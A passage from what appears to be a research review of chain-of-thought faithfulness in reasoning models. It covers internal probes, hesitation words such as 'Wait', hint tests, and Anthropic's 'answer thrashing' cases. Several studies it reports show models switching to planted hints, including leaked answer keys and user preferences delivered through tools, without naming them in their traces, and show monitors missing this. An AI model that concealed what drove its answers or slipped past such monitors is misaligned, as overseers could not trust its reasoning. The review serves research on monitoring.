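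They quantify the pattern by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rises over the trace. If the probe's accuracy rose steadily from 80% to 100% and the monitor's from 10% to 100%, the slopes would be 0.2 and 0.9, a difference of 0.7. A difference near zero means the text and the internal state gain information at about the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
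|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very clear for R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. The measure doesn't count a constant lead, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. Some of the gap on easy questions comes from the monitor's instructions, which require it to reply "N/A" while the model is still going through the options, even if the answer is obvious.

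Two of R1's traces illustrate the difference. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. From the first step, the probe's confidence in the final answer held steady above 90%. The other question asked what a line of Python 2 code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence in one answer climbed to 90%, but at step 38 the model wrote that the versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

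In the second trace, a probe confidence of 90% did not mean that the model had finished deciding, because further reasoning changed the answer. R1 might also have found a reason to change its answer in the first trace, when it went through the options for "New World Order".

On average, though, stopping early saved many tokens with little loss of accuracy. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. The paper's abstract gives different savings for "similar accuracy", up to 80% and 30% respectively.

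### Small students start with less of an answer

The same comparison on R1's Qwen students used only MMLU-Redux, because GPQA-Diamond was too hard for the smaller ones. Averaged over the trace, the best probe predicted the final answer 55% of the time for the 1.5B student, 64% for the 7B, 72% for the 14B and 73% for the 32B, compared with 88% for the full R1. For the 1.5B student, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply in the second half of the trace.

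The gap between probe and monitor was also smaller in the smaller students, especially early in the trace. Boppana and colleagues explain that a small model may need to reason through a question that R1 can answer from memory. On an easy question, a distilled model's written reasoning may therefore match its internal state better than its teacher's reasoning matches the teacher's, simply because the student has not settled on an answer yet.

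This evidence is weaker than the evidence on R1. Most of the probes on the 14B student's layers failed, perhaps because their training was unstable, so a low score can result from a bad probe even when the layer encodes the answer. Forced answering was also inconclusive because its accuracy fell in the second half of the 14B and 32B students' traces. These models may not have been trained on anything like a sudden demand for an answer.

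### Hesitation in confident and less confident traces

Boppana and colleagues then asked whether models hesitate when the probe is confident. They counted a trace as confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step, where a step is a paragraph. This was true of 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514. Gemini labelled three kinds of turning point, and the table gives their number per step.

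| | R1, confident | R1, other | GPT-OSS, confident | GPT-OSS, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realisations | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracks | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

R1 therefore had 2 turning points per 100 steps in confident traces and 4.5 in the others. According to the abstract, turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence, but a ratio of about two to one is too small to support that. Combined with R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step, these figures imply that roughly 15% of its turning points came from traces in which the probe's confidence never wavered. The share for GPT-OSS is about 10%.

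The difference still counts against the view that hesitation is pure habit, because a habit unrelated to the model's state would appear equally often in both groups. But the two groups contain different questions. A model that had merely learned to write "Wait" on hard-looking problems would show the same pattern, since the probe is also less confident on those problems. The instructions for Gemini to flag only "genuine course changes" may also have excluded many routine rechecks, which could be the most habitual kind of hesitation.

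Stronger evidence would be a shift in confidence close to each turning point. Boppana and colleagues looked for turning points within 10 steps of a change of at least 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after such a shift as at other times, and GPT-OSS did so in 59% of cases compared with 35%. On GPQA-Diamond, the relationship disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS. The results also changed substantially with the window size and threshold, so they do not show whether the shift leads to the words or results from them.

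*Oops, Wait* (2026) found that many "waits" occur near a jump in the probability of the answer. Those before the jump tend to push the reasoning forward, as in "Wait, but in this case", while those after it tend to introduce a check of what the model has already found. The same word can therefore accompany different internal states within a single trace, so averaging over all the waits would hide any link between hesitation and confidence.

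### Making a model more or less confident

Boppana and colleagues report the turning points for R1 and GPT-OSS, but not for the students. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B alongside two models of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3 32B Think. They studied the moment after the model proposes an answer, when it can stop or reconsider. The R1 student stuck to a single answer in 87.6% of its traces, but proposed it 4.7 times on average.

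Each time the model proposed an answer, the researchers added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded which digits the model assigned high probability. They then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from the average for high ratings to get a confidence direction.

Next they removed the question about confidence and applied the direction at the last token of a proposal. In the R1 student, adding it lowered the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or similar by 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 40 points. Although the direction came from the model's ratings rather than from examples of backtracking, it controlled backtracking about as well as a direction derived from final and earlier proposals. That second direction barely changed the ratings. This suggests that confidence is one influence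 on whether the model writes "Wait", rather than the same thing as the tendency to write it.

The results were less consistent without steering. In all three models, the probability of a backtracking word tended to be lower when activations were further along the confidence direction, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.68. Position along this direction also correlated with actually stopping in the two models trained with reinforcement learning (0.49 and 0.64), but that correlation was zero in the R1 student.

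This contrast is puzzling because a backtracking word follows at least half of the earlier proposals but no more than about 2% of the final ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping. That would fit the R1 students, which were trained without reinforcement learning, but one distilled model is not enough to establish it.

Gently steering the R1 student from the start of its traces shortened them by 20% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average. Starting after 5,000 tokens halved the reduction in length and cut the accuracy loss to 0.7 points. Cheng and colleagues think that applying confidence too early makes a model skip doubts at steps where they are needed.

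Adding a sentence such as "I am confident that the answer is" to the R1 student's trace made the model more likely to finish soon afterwards than steering did, although steering did more to suppress an immediate "Wait". High confidence is not the only thing that ends a trace, since models sometimes stopped after writing that they had spent a long time and would go with what they had.

### An early guess that conflicts with the reasoning

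A model may also doubt a correct result because it conflicts with an earlier guess. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes R1 counting the r's in "strawberry" and getting three, but continuing to recheck. When R1 has to answer without reasoning, it says two. On an AIME problem whose answer is 211, its immediate guesses are around 20, and it again keeps checking after finding the right answer.

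Dang and colleagues collected 64 immediate answers per question from R1, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, then measured how far these answers were from the one given after reasoning. They split the questions in half by this distance. The table shows the average length of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's traces in each half.

| Task | Guess close to final answer | Guess far from final answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
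| Counting letters, in Chinese | 944 tokens | 1,229 tokens | +30% |
| Logic puzzles | 5,714 tokens | 6,928 tokens | +21% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,882 tokens | 12,710 tokens | +43% |

Hard questions could cause both bad guesses and long traces. Dang and colleagues reply that the models took about the same number of tokens to reach their first answer in both groups, and that the extra text came afterwards. This is some evidence against that explanation, though time to a first answer is a rough measure of difficulty. On AIME, the distance is also measured numerically, so a guess on a problem with a large answer tends to count as bad.

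To test the cause, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the student's prompt as soon as the student had written a first answer. The text after that answer became 31% to 54% shorter across tasks, and the student solved one more problem on AIME 2024 and three more on AIME 2025. Some of these gains came from traces that would otherwise have repeated themselves endlessly. Dang and colleagues argue that the model could no longer reread the question and return to its guess. But a model without the question also can't check whether it read the question correctly or met every condition, so it would probably write less even if it had never made a guess.

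Changing the guess itself is a better test. Researchers fine-tuned the student on short statements that gave the answers to particular letter-counting questions without any reasoning, then asked it those questions. As a control, they trained other copies on statements about different questions.

| Questions and training | Average length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Good guesses, control | 355.5 tokens | 89.5% |
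| Good guesses, trained on wrong answers | 454.9 tokens | 83.4% |
| Bad guesses, control | 600.8 tokens | 67.0% |
| Bad guesses, trained on correct answers | 412.1 tokens | 76.6% |

Wrong statements made the traces 28% longer, and correct ones made them 31% shorter. This is good causal evidence that what a model has learned about an answer affects how long it reasons, at least for counting letters. It also fits the results on R1's easy questions, where the model has little to reconsider when an early answer agrees with the reasoning.

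Dang and colleagues also found that the student's attention to the question was more than four times as high during reflection as in the rest of the trace. This could be how the early guess returns, but a genuine check would also involve attention to the question.

The early guess may also cause some loops. In the letter-counting task, 6.6% of the student's traces ended in word-for-word repetition when the last number in the text was far from its early guesses, compared with 2.8% when it was close. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a possible trigger besides those Pipis and colleagues proposed.

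A model can backtrack in this way without writing a word like "Wait", even if models that reason in text often use one. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that reason through repeated internal computation instead of text. At first, these models often favoured the wrong option that most resembled the question, but they sometimes abandoned it later.

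### Where "Wait" comes from inside the model

R1's students learned to write "Wait" from their teacher's traces, but they may have built the habit on something their base models already represented. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested this with R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base, Llama-3.1-8B:

1. They had GPT-4o mark the backtracking sentences in 300 reasoning traces.
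2. They ran the traces through the base model and recorded its activations at layer 10 of 32, between 13 and 8 tokens before each of these sentences began.
3. They averaged these activations and subtracted the average over the traces in general.
4. They added the resulting direction to each model while it wrote, and counted how many of its words were "wait" or "hmm".

The distilled model wrote these words much more often, but the base model did not backtrack. A direction calculated from the distilled model's own activations had the same effects, and the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. So the base model's activations already contain a signal that tends to come before backtracking, and distillation trained the distilled model to respond to it.

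The direction does not directly raise the score of "wait", so it must work through later layers. It worked better than several controls, including directions taken from deductions and from restatements of the problem. Random noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often, which suggests disturbed activations can also prompt the word.

Ward, Lin and colleagues tested whether this direction represents uncertainty, but they write in a shorter account of the work that the results were inconclusive. The direction also performed poorly as a probe for backtracking. It was active through much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. The researchers think it is one of several signals that the model combines.

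A later comparison found less continuity between distilled models and their bases. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built hybrids by switching on reasoning mechanisms in base models at suitable moments. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the performance gap between base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap for distilled versions. They conclude that distillation mostly installs new mechanisms. That conclusion is compatible with Ward and colleagues' result if the signal comes from the base model and the distilled model has learned a new response to it.

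Troitskii and colleagues looked at the same R1 student just before it writes "wait". They used a crosscoder, which breaks the activations of two models into a shared set of simpler features. Theirs had 32,768 features and covered layer 15 of the student and its base model. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the probability of "wait". They then examined the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

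Surprisingly many of the features that lowered the probability of "wait" belonged mainly to the student and not to the base model, so distillation seems to have taught the student when not to write "wait" as well as when to write it. Features that raised the probability often made the model repeat "wait" when amplified, and may do little more than promote the word. Features that lowered it produced most of the more varied effects on the reasoning.

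The model originally solved 81 of 100 mathematics problems. Amplifying a feature that promotes "wait" during the first 100 tokens of each answer reduced this to 61. Amplifying three features that suppress "wait", one at a time, gave scores of 79, 81 and 84. All four features made the responses longer, by 21% to 45%, even those that suppress "wait". The features affect how the model reasons, but these results don't show whether any of them represents uncertainty.

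### Information that is present but perhaps unused

In the strictest sense, a written doubt is "faithful" only if it has an internal counterpart that also helps to produce the behaviour. Most of the probing results show at most that the counterpart exists. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that a model reasons mainly in its activations and that the text reports this reasoning only partially. Even so, he treats results from probes alone, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, as evidence about timing unless a further experiment shows that changing the activations changes the outcome. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) notes that earlier research had not established whether correctness is encoded in a direction that can reliably guide a model to the right solution.

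A probe may also work out part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's internal state. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training a probe on random answer labels and showing that it could not predict the model's real answers. But random labels can't teach a probe to answer questions, so this control is weak evidence about a probe trained on real labels. Forced answering is better evidence, because the model itself produces the early answer.

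The gap between reading activations and observing a computation is wider in VERITAS, a method for detecting unfaithful traces. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, which translates each layer's activations into the words they make the model more likely to produce and tracks how those words change over the trace. A classifier then compares this pattern with those of traces already labelled faithful or unfaithful. Traces labelled faithful were more strongly associated with words such as "text", "provided" and "assess".

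Averaged over five datasets, VERITAS scored 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The best competing methods scored 0.655 and 0.644. VERITAS did best on traces that followed a misleading hint, where the label depended on whether the trace acknowledged the hint, and worst on biomedical questions, at 0.641 and 0.621.

However, VERITAS usually uses activations from a model that did not write the trace. Wang and colleagues feed finished traces into Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B and record that model's activations as it processes them. The results therefore show that these activations help to classify the text, but they do not show how the original model reached its answer. The text-only judges in the comparison were small models not trained on the labels, so a classifier trained on the words alone might close part of the gap. In Li and colleagues' study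 of code analyses, such a classifier did about as well as probes.

Researchers can get closer to showing that a model uses an internal signal by disabling parts of the model. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used R1's recipe to train a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model always wrote its working in the same format, which made its checks easy to locate. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, could stop the model from verifying its answers. The researchers found similar components in a general-purpose R1 model, but ordinary traces contain many kinds of check, and three heads may not control them all.

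## Planted hints: whether the trace names what changed the answer

Researchers cannot list everything that influences a model's answer, so they add an influence of their own and check whether it appears in the trace. This tests one sense of faithfulness, which is whether the trace includes the factors that affected the answer. The test requires no access to weights or activations, so it works on any model that shows its trace.

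### How the test works

Young uses a typical version of the test:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and switches to the hinted option on 40 of them. If 10 of those 40 traces mention the hint, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. The rate excludes the other 160 questions, even if the hint affected how the model reasoned about them.

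Some switches may also be accidental. If the model would have switched on 4 of the 40 questions after any small change to the prompt, the hint didn't cause those switches. They should be excluded, which makes the rate 10 out of 36, or 28%. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found accidental switches on about 1% to 5% of questions, while the hints they studied made reasoning models switch on roughly 10% to 30%.

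### Two headlines about R1

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 with older models such as GPT-3.5. In one experiment they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A), and in another they added a suggested answer. The models' answers shifted, and their explanations gave plausible reasons without mentioning the pattern or the suggestion.

Chua and Evans repeated the test on three reasoning models. Their judge, another language model, accepted a trace only if it described the hint's effect on the answer, so repeating the hint was not enough.

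| Hint | R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | QwQ-32B-Preview | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option, as in the worked examples | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 6% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| The user objects and asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

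Three months later, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a study with much less encouraging results. Young reports that they used six types of hint and found that, when a hint changed the model's answer, R1 acknowledged it 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25% of the time.

The two studies seem to differ mainly because they emphasise different comparisons. Chua and Evans lead with the professor's opinion, a hint that R1 acknowledged unusually often, and compare R1's 59% with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. Chen and colleagues combine several hints and compare the result with full disclosure. R1's simple average over the five hints in the table is only about 25%, so Chua and Evans' results are no better for R1 than Chen and colleagues'.

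Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary models acknowledge hints less often because developers train them with reward models, which score the whole response for how good it looks, whereas R1's main training largely ignored the reasoning. When they used GPT-4o as a reward model, it preferred responses that didn't mention the hint. This is indirect evidence, since GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the reward models developers actually used.

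### Twelve open models

Young's *Lie to Me*, from March 2026, tests 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7% of the traces openly depended on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size.

None of the 12 models is listed as distilled. Four had supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, but the results can't show how students trained only on R1's traces would behave.

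Young also scored the traces with a second method, which accepted any trace containing a telltale phrase, such as "the professor said", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The table leaves out the sixth hint, a reordering of the options, because it rarely changed an answer.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
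| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but only about half made clear that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention a hint in its trace, appear to set it aside, and still give the hinted answer.

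The choice of judge also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh with Claude as judge and first with the other method, although Young writes that the ranking is stable. R1 scores 74.8% with Claude and 94.8% with the other method, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young attributes the difference from the earlier study to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A single figure for R1's faithfulness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and scoring rule were used.

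Keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young calls this suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select one option, so it gave a short answer that left out most of its reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will miss most acknowledgements of the hint.

### Hints that arrive through tools

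A model working as an agent also reads emails, notes and web pages, and any of these can influence its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. They presented the same text either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call that they had written into the conversation. The text was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

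A trace passed only if it included a statement of the decision to tailor the answer to the preference. For all 15 models, such statements were 8 to 77 percentage points less common when the information came through a tool. They were also less common when the models had to infer the preference from raw material.

Gema and colleagues then calculated how often a model follows the preference without stating the decision in its trace. If F is the share of answers that match the preference, and V is the share of those whose traces state the decision, the rate is F(1 − V). For example, if half of the answers match and 60% of their traces state the decision, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. In every model, this rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools.

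Some of the matching answers may be coincidences. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model took a firm position without the information. But each scenario came in two versions with opposite preferences, so a model that picked a side for other reasons would match about half the time, and the actual share was 43% to 58%. If information from tools had less influence on the answers, more of the matches would be coincidental and there would be less influence for the traces to show.

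Instructing models in the prompt to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably solve the problem. The gap between tools and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models more often followed preferences in user messages without saying so.

Giving the monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, the trace as well as the answer slightly improved its detection when the information was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the information came through a tool.

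### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unstated influences in ordinary questions by asking each one in both directions. For example, they asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "No" to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times. In the traces printed in the paper, it compared hemispheres for the first question, but for the second it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

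They tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten answers per question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, the model favoured "Yes" or "No" by at least 5 points more than an even split.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against this preference.

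GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5% of pairs. The rate was 0.37% (about 18 pairs) for R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

R1's 0.37% is compatible with its much higher omission rates in the hint studies. Those studies count only answers that a hint changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues count all pairs, including the many on which the model had no bias to leave out. Arcuschin and colleagues also use strict conditions that miss weaker biases.

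A preference for "No" may not cause every contradiction. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change in wording could make the model recall different facts, in which case the trace might accurately report the model's reasons. But they also found that a model's activations partly encode the bias before the reasoning starts, and that models sometimes change a fact for only one of the two questions. Chance explains some cases but not most, since an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified when the researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates.

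### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a trace alone is not enough to explain a model's answer, although it remains useful for communication and monitoring. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), a reply to an earlier version of that paper, objects that hint tests treat incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation involves many factors at once, and a readable trace has to leave some of them out. On this view, a trace that omits the professor may still describe other parts of the computation correctly.

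Their first experiment tested this by sampling repeatedly. They generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses that followed the hint also mentioned it. If *c* out of *n* such responses mention it, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. For the professor's hint, the chance reached almost 90% with 16 responses from Gemma-3-4B, but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. With hints in metadata or marked by black squares, more samples hardly helped any of the three.

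This is weak evidence that the typical trace is merely incomplete. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89% of the time, but a user who reads a single trace would see no mention of it 87% of the time. The probability of at least one mention rises with the number of responses, so the steady rise doesn't count against chance, although Zaman and Srivastava argue that it does. The experiment increased the number of responses but not their length, so it didn't test their other explanation, that tight token limits cause the omissions. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

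In the second, stronger experiment, Zaman and Srivastava took traces that did not mention the hint and separated two ways the hint could affect the answer. The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added to the question but the original trace stays the same. The indirect effect is the change when the question has no hint but the model receives the trace it wrote when given the hint.

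For example, suppose the hinted answer normally has a probability of 5%. Adding only the hint raises it to 25%, and substituting only the new trace raises it to 45%. The direct effect is then 20 points and the indirect effect 40 points. (These figures are invented.)

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three small models on all three test sets, so the traces influenced the answers rather than just explaining them afterwards. Macar and colleagues found the same in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B when they moved sentences from hinted traces into a prompt without the hint. But in Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of hints in metadata was negative, so the trace made the hinted answer less likely.

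Zaman and Srivastava also report that their judge was poor at detecting whether a trace mentions the hint. It found only 31% of the mentions that people found, and 36% of the mentions it reported were correct. Their conclusions did not change when they repeated some of their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words.

These experiments show that a trace can affect the answer without naming the hint, but such a trace doesn't necessarily explain why the model changed its answer. Even if every step of a one-sided argument for the professor's option contributed to the answer, leaving out the hint could mislead a reader who wants to know whether the professor's opinion mattered.

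Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, offer evidence that the hint's effect is partly predictable before the trace begins. They trained probes on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using only cases whose traces did not mention the hint. Before the model had written anything, the probes predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer, with ranking scores of 0.65 to 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. In distinguishing answers the hint had changed from answers that would have matched it anyway, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole trace.

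This doesn't prove that the model had already chosen its answer. A hint most easily changes the answer when the model is unsure, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising questions that make the model unsure. Mirtaheri and Belkin also found that, at the end of the trace, probes could often identify the hinted option even when the model had not followed the hint. They leave open whether the features their probes detect help cause the switch.

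### What hints do to hesitation

Leaving a hint out of the trace does not show that a written doubt is false. Suppose a model gets 9, a note in the prompt gives the answer as 10, and the trace continues, "Wait, maybe I miscounted." The conflict with the note may have lowered the model's confidence. The doubt would then match the model's internal state, even though the trace omits its cause.

A model can also mention the hint when it expresses doubt. In one R1 trace printed by Chua and Evans, the model writes "Wait, the answer given by the Stanford professor was" and then adopts the professor's answer.

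Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured whether hints change how often a model rechecks its work. They tested R1 on 445 short logic puzzles about the order of objects. Every hint pointed to option A, which was correct in 146 puzzles and wrong in 299. The weak hint was a user's tentative suggestion, and the strong one was a developer's note giving A as the correct answer. They counted a trace as rechecking if it contained phrases such as "double-check" or tried other arrangements of the objects.

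| Hint | Mentions hint, A correct | Rechecks, A correct | Mentions hint, A wrong | Rechecks, A wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.3% | – | 62.9% |
| User's suggestion | 4.1% | 54.8% | 29.8% | 71.9% |
| Developer's note | 1.4% | 45.2% | 94.6% | 99.7% |

R1 mentioned the developer's note in 94.6% of cases when it was harmful and in under 2% when it was helpful. These rates cover all answers, while those in the other hint studies cover only answers that changed. The harmful note made R1 switch to A only 31 times, and R1 mentioned the note in 30 of those cases. The usual test would therefore have given R1 a nearly perfect score and excluded the helpful hints, because a hint that agrees with the model's answer can't change it.

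A model that solves a puzzle without using the note has no influence to report. Cornish and Rogers reply that the model must still choose to ignore the note, but a model can fail to use information without choosing to. A better reply is that the helpful note lowered rechecking by 17 points, although only two of the 146 traces mentioned it. So the note affected reasoning that didn't mention it. The changes with the weaker hint were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

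Cornish and Rogers also argue that interjections such as "Hmm" and "Wait no" imitate human speech, because a model that generates one token at a time has no need for them. But their measurements suggest that the rechecking, at least, is more than a fixed stylistic habit, since it became less common when the hint agreed with the solution and almost universal when the two conflicted. Similarly, Dang and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reasons for longer when its early guess conflicts with its result. With the harmful note, however, some of the rechecking consists of attempts to reconcile the note with the puzzle rather than unprompted doubt about a step. Some groups were too small for Cornish and Rogers to compare rechecking in traces that did and didn't mention the hint.

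The model they tested may have been one of R1's distilled students. They ran it on their own hardware with Ollama, a program that offers the students under the same name as the full model, and the paper doesn't give the size of the one they ran.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) reports a related experiment on models including R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The researchers gave the models problems from ReliableMath, an existing mathematics set in which most problems have no solution because information is missing or contradictory, and warned them that a problem might be unsolvable. They then compared two probes on the activations behind the final response, one predicting whether the problem was solvable and the other whether the model would call it solvable. With the stronger of two general warnings, only the prediction of what the model would call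 the problem changed in 36.6% of cases, and only the prediction of whether it was solvable changed in 9.1%.

Xiros and colleagues conclude that the warning mainly changes what the model writes, not its internal assessment of whether a problem is solvable. If so, a prompt could make a student express more doubt about a problem without changing that assessment. But this result comes partly from how the probes were trained. The first probe was trained on true solvability, which is the same with every prompt, so it learned to give the same prediction with or without the warning. The second was trained on verdicts that changed with the prompt.

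## Hesitation and faithfulness in deployed models

Most of the experiments described so far used open-weight models, and many used small models distilled from R1. Outsiders can rarely examine commercial models in the same way. Evidence on those models comes mainly from system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model, and from institutes that test models before release.

### A model that keeps writing the wrong answer

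While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found traces in which the model worked out one answer but kept writing another, a behaviour the company calls "answer thrashing". The main example in the model's *System Card* (2026) is a triangle-area problem. The model correctly reached −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but wrote 48. It checked, got 24, and then gave 48 again. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", corrected itself several more times, and suggested that a demon had possessed it. At the end it derived 24 once more and put 48 in the answer box.

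Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with a wrong answer key. In this case the correct answer was 24, but training had given the model a higher reward for 48. If Anthropic's algorithm gives every token of an attempt the same score, as GRPO does, an attempt that derives 24 and then writes 48 gets full credit for both steps, so training would reinforce the contradiction.

Two analyses of the model's internals support this account. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features contribute to an output, traced the "48" to a feature that promotes writing 48. That feature was already active in the problem statement, before any reasoning. Anthropic also applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, to a token from the problem statement. The oracle described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

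This trace is faithful in only one of the three senses. The final answer contradicts the written derivation, so the derivation did not determine it. The trace also leaves out the factor that mattered, the earlier reward for 48, and gives a demon as the cause instead. But the model's expressions of trouble were accurate in that they matched a conflict inside the model, between reasoning that leads to 24 and a feature that promotes 48.

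In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts, and about 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6. If 0.01% is the rate for Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%. The model usually recovers, but it sometimes gives up and returns an empty answer. Anthropic did not see this distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and expects it to be rare in deployment for both models.

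The later card also revises the explanation. Wrong answer keys can't account for every case, because Mythos Preview also thrashed over variable names in code. *Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on the card, describes the model trying to type "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but repeatedly producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general, not just memorised answers, can cause thrashing.

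### Thrashing compared with looping

Pipis and colleagues attribute loops in distilled students to a step where the student can't identify the right move, so going back becomes the most likely one. A thrashing model, by contrast, has already found the right step and written it down, often several times. It fails at one word or number, where a memorised continuation outweighs the result it has just derived. Repetition may strengthen both patterns, since each mistaken "48" becomes part of the text that the model is continuing.

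Loops and thrashing also call for different remedies. Liquid AI reduced loops without teaching the model anything new about the problem. To fix thrashing, the developer has to correct the answer key or whatever else caused the model to learn the wrong sequence.

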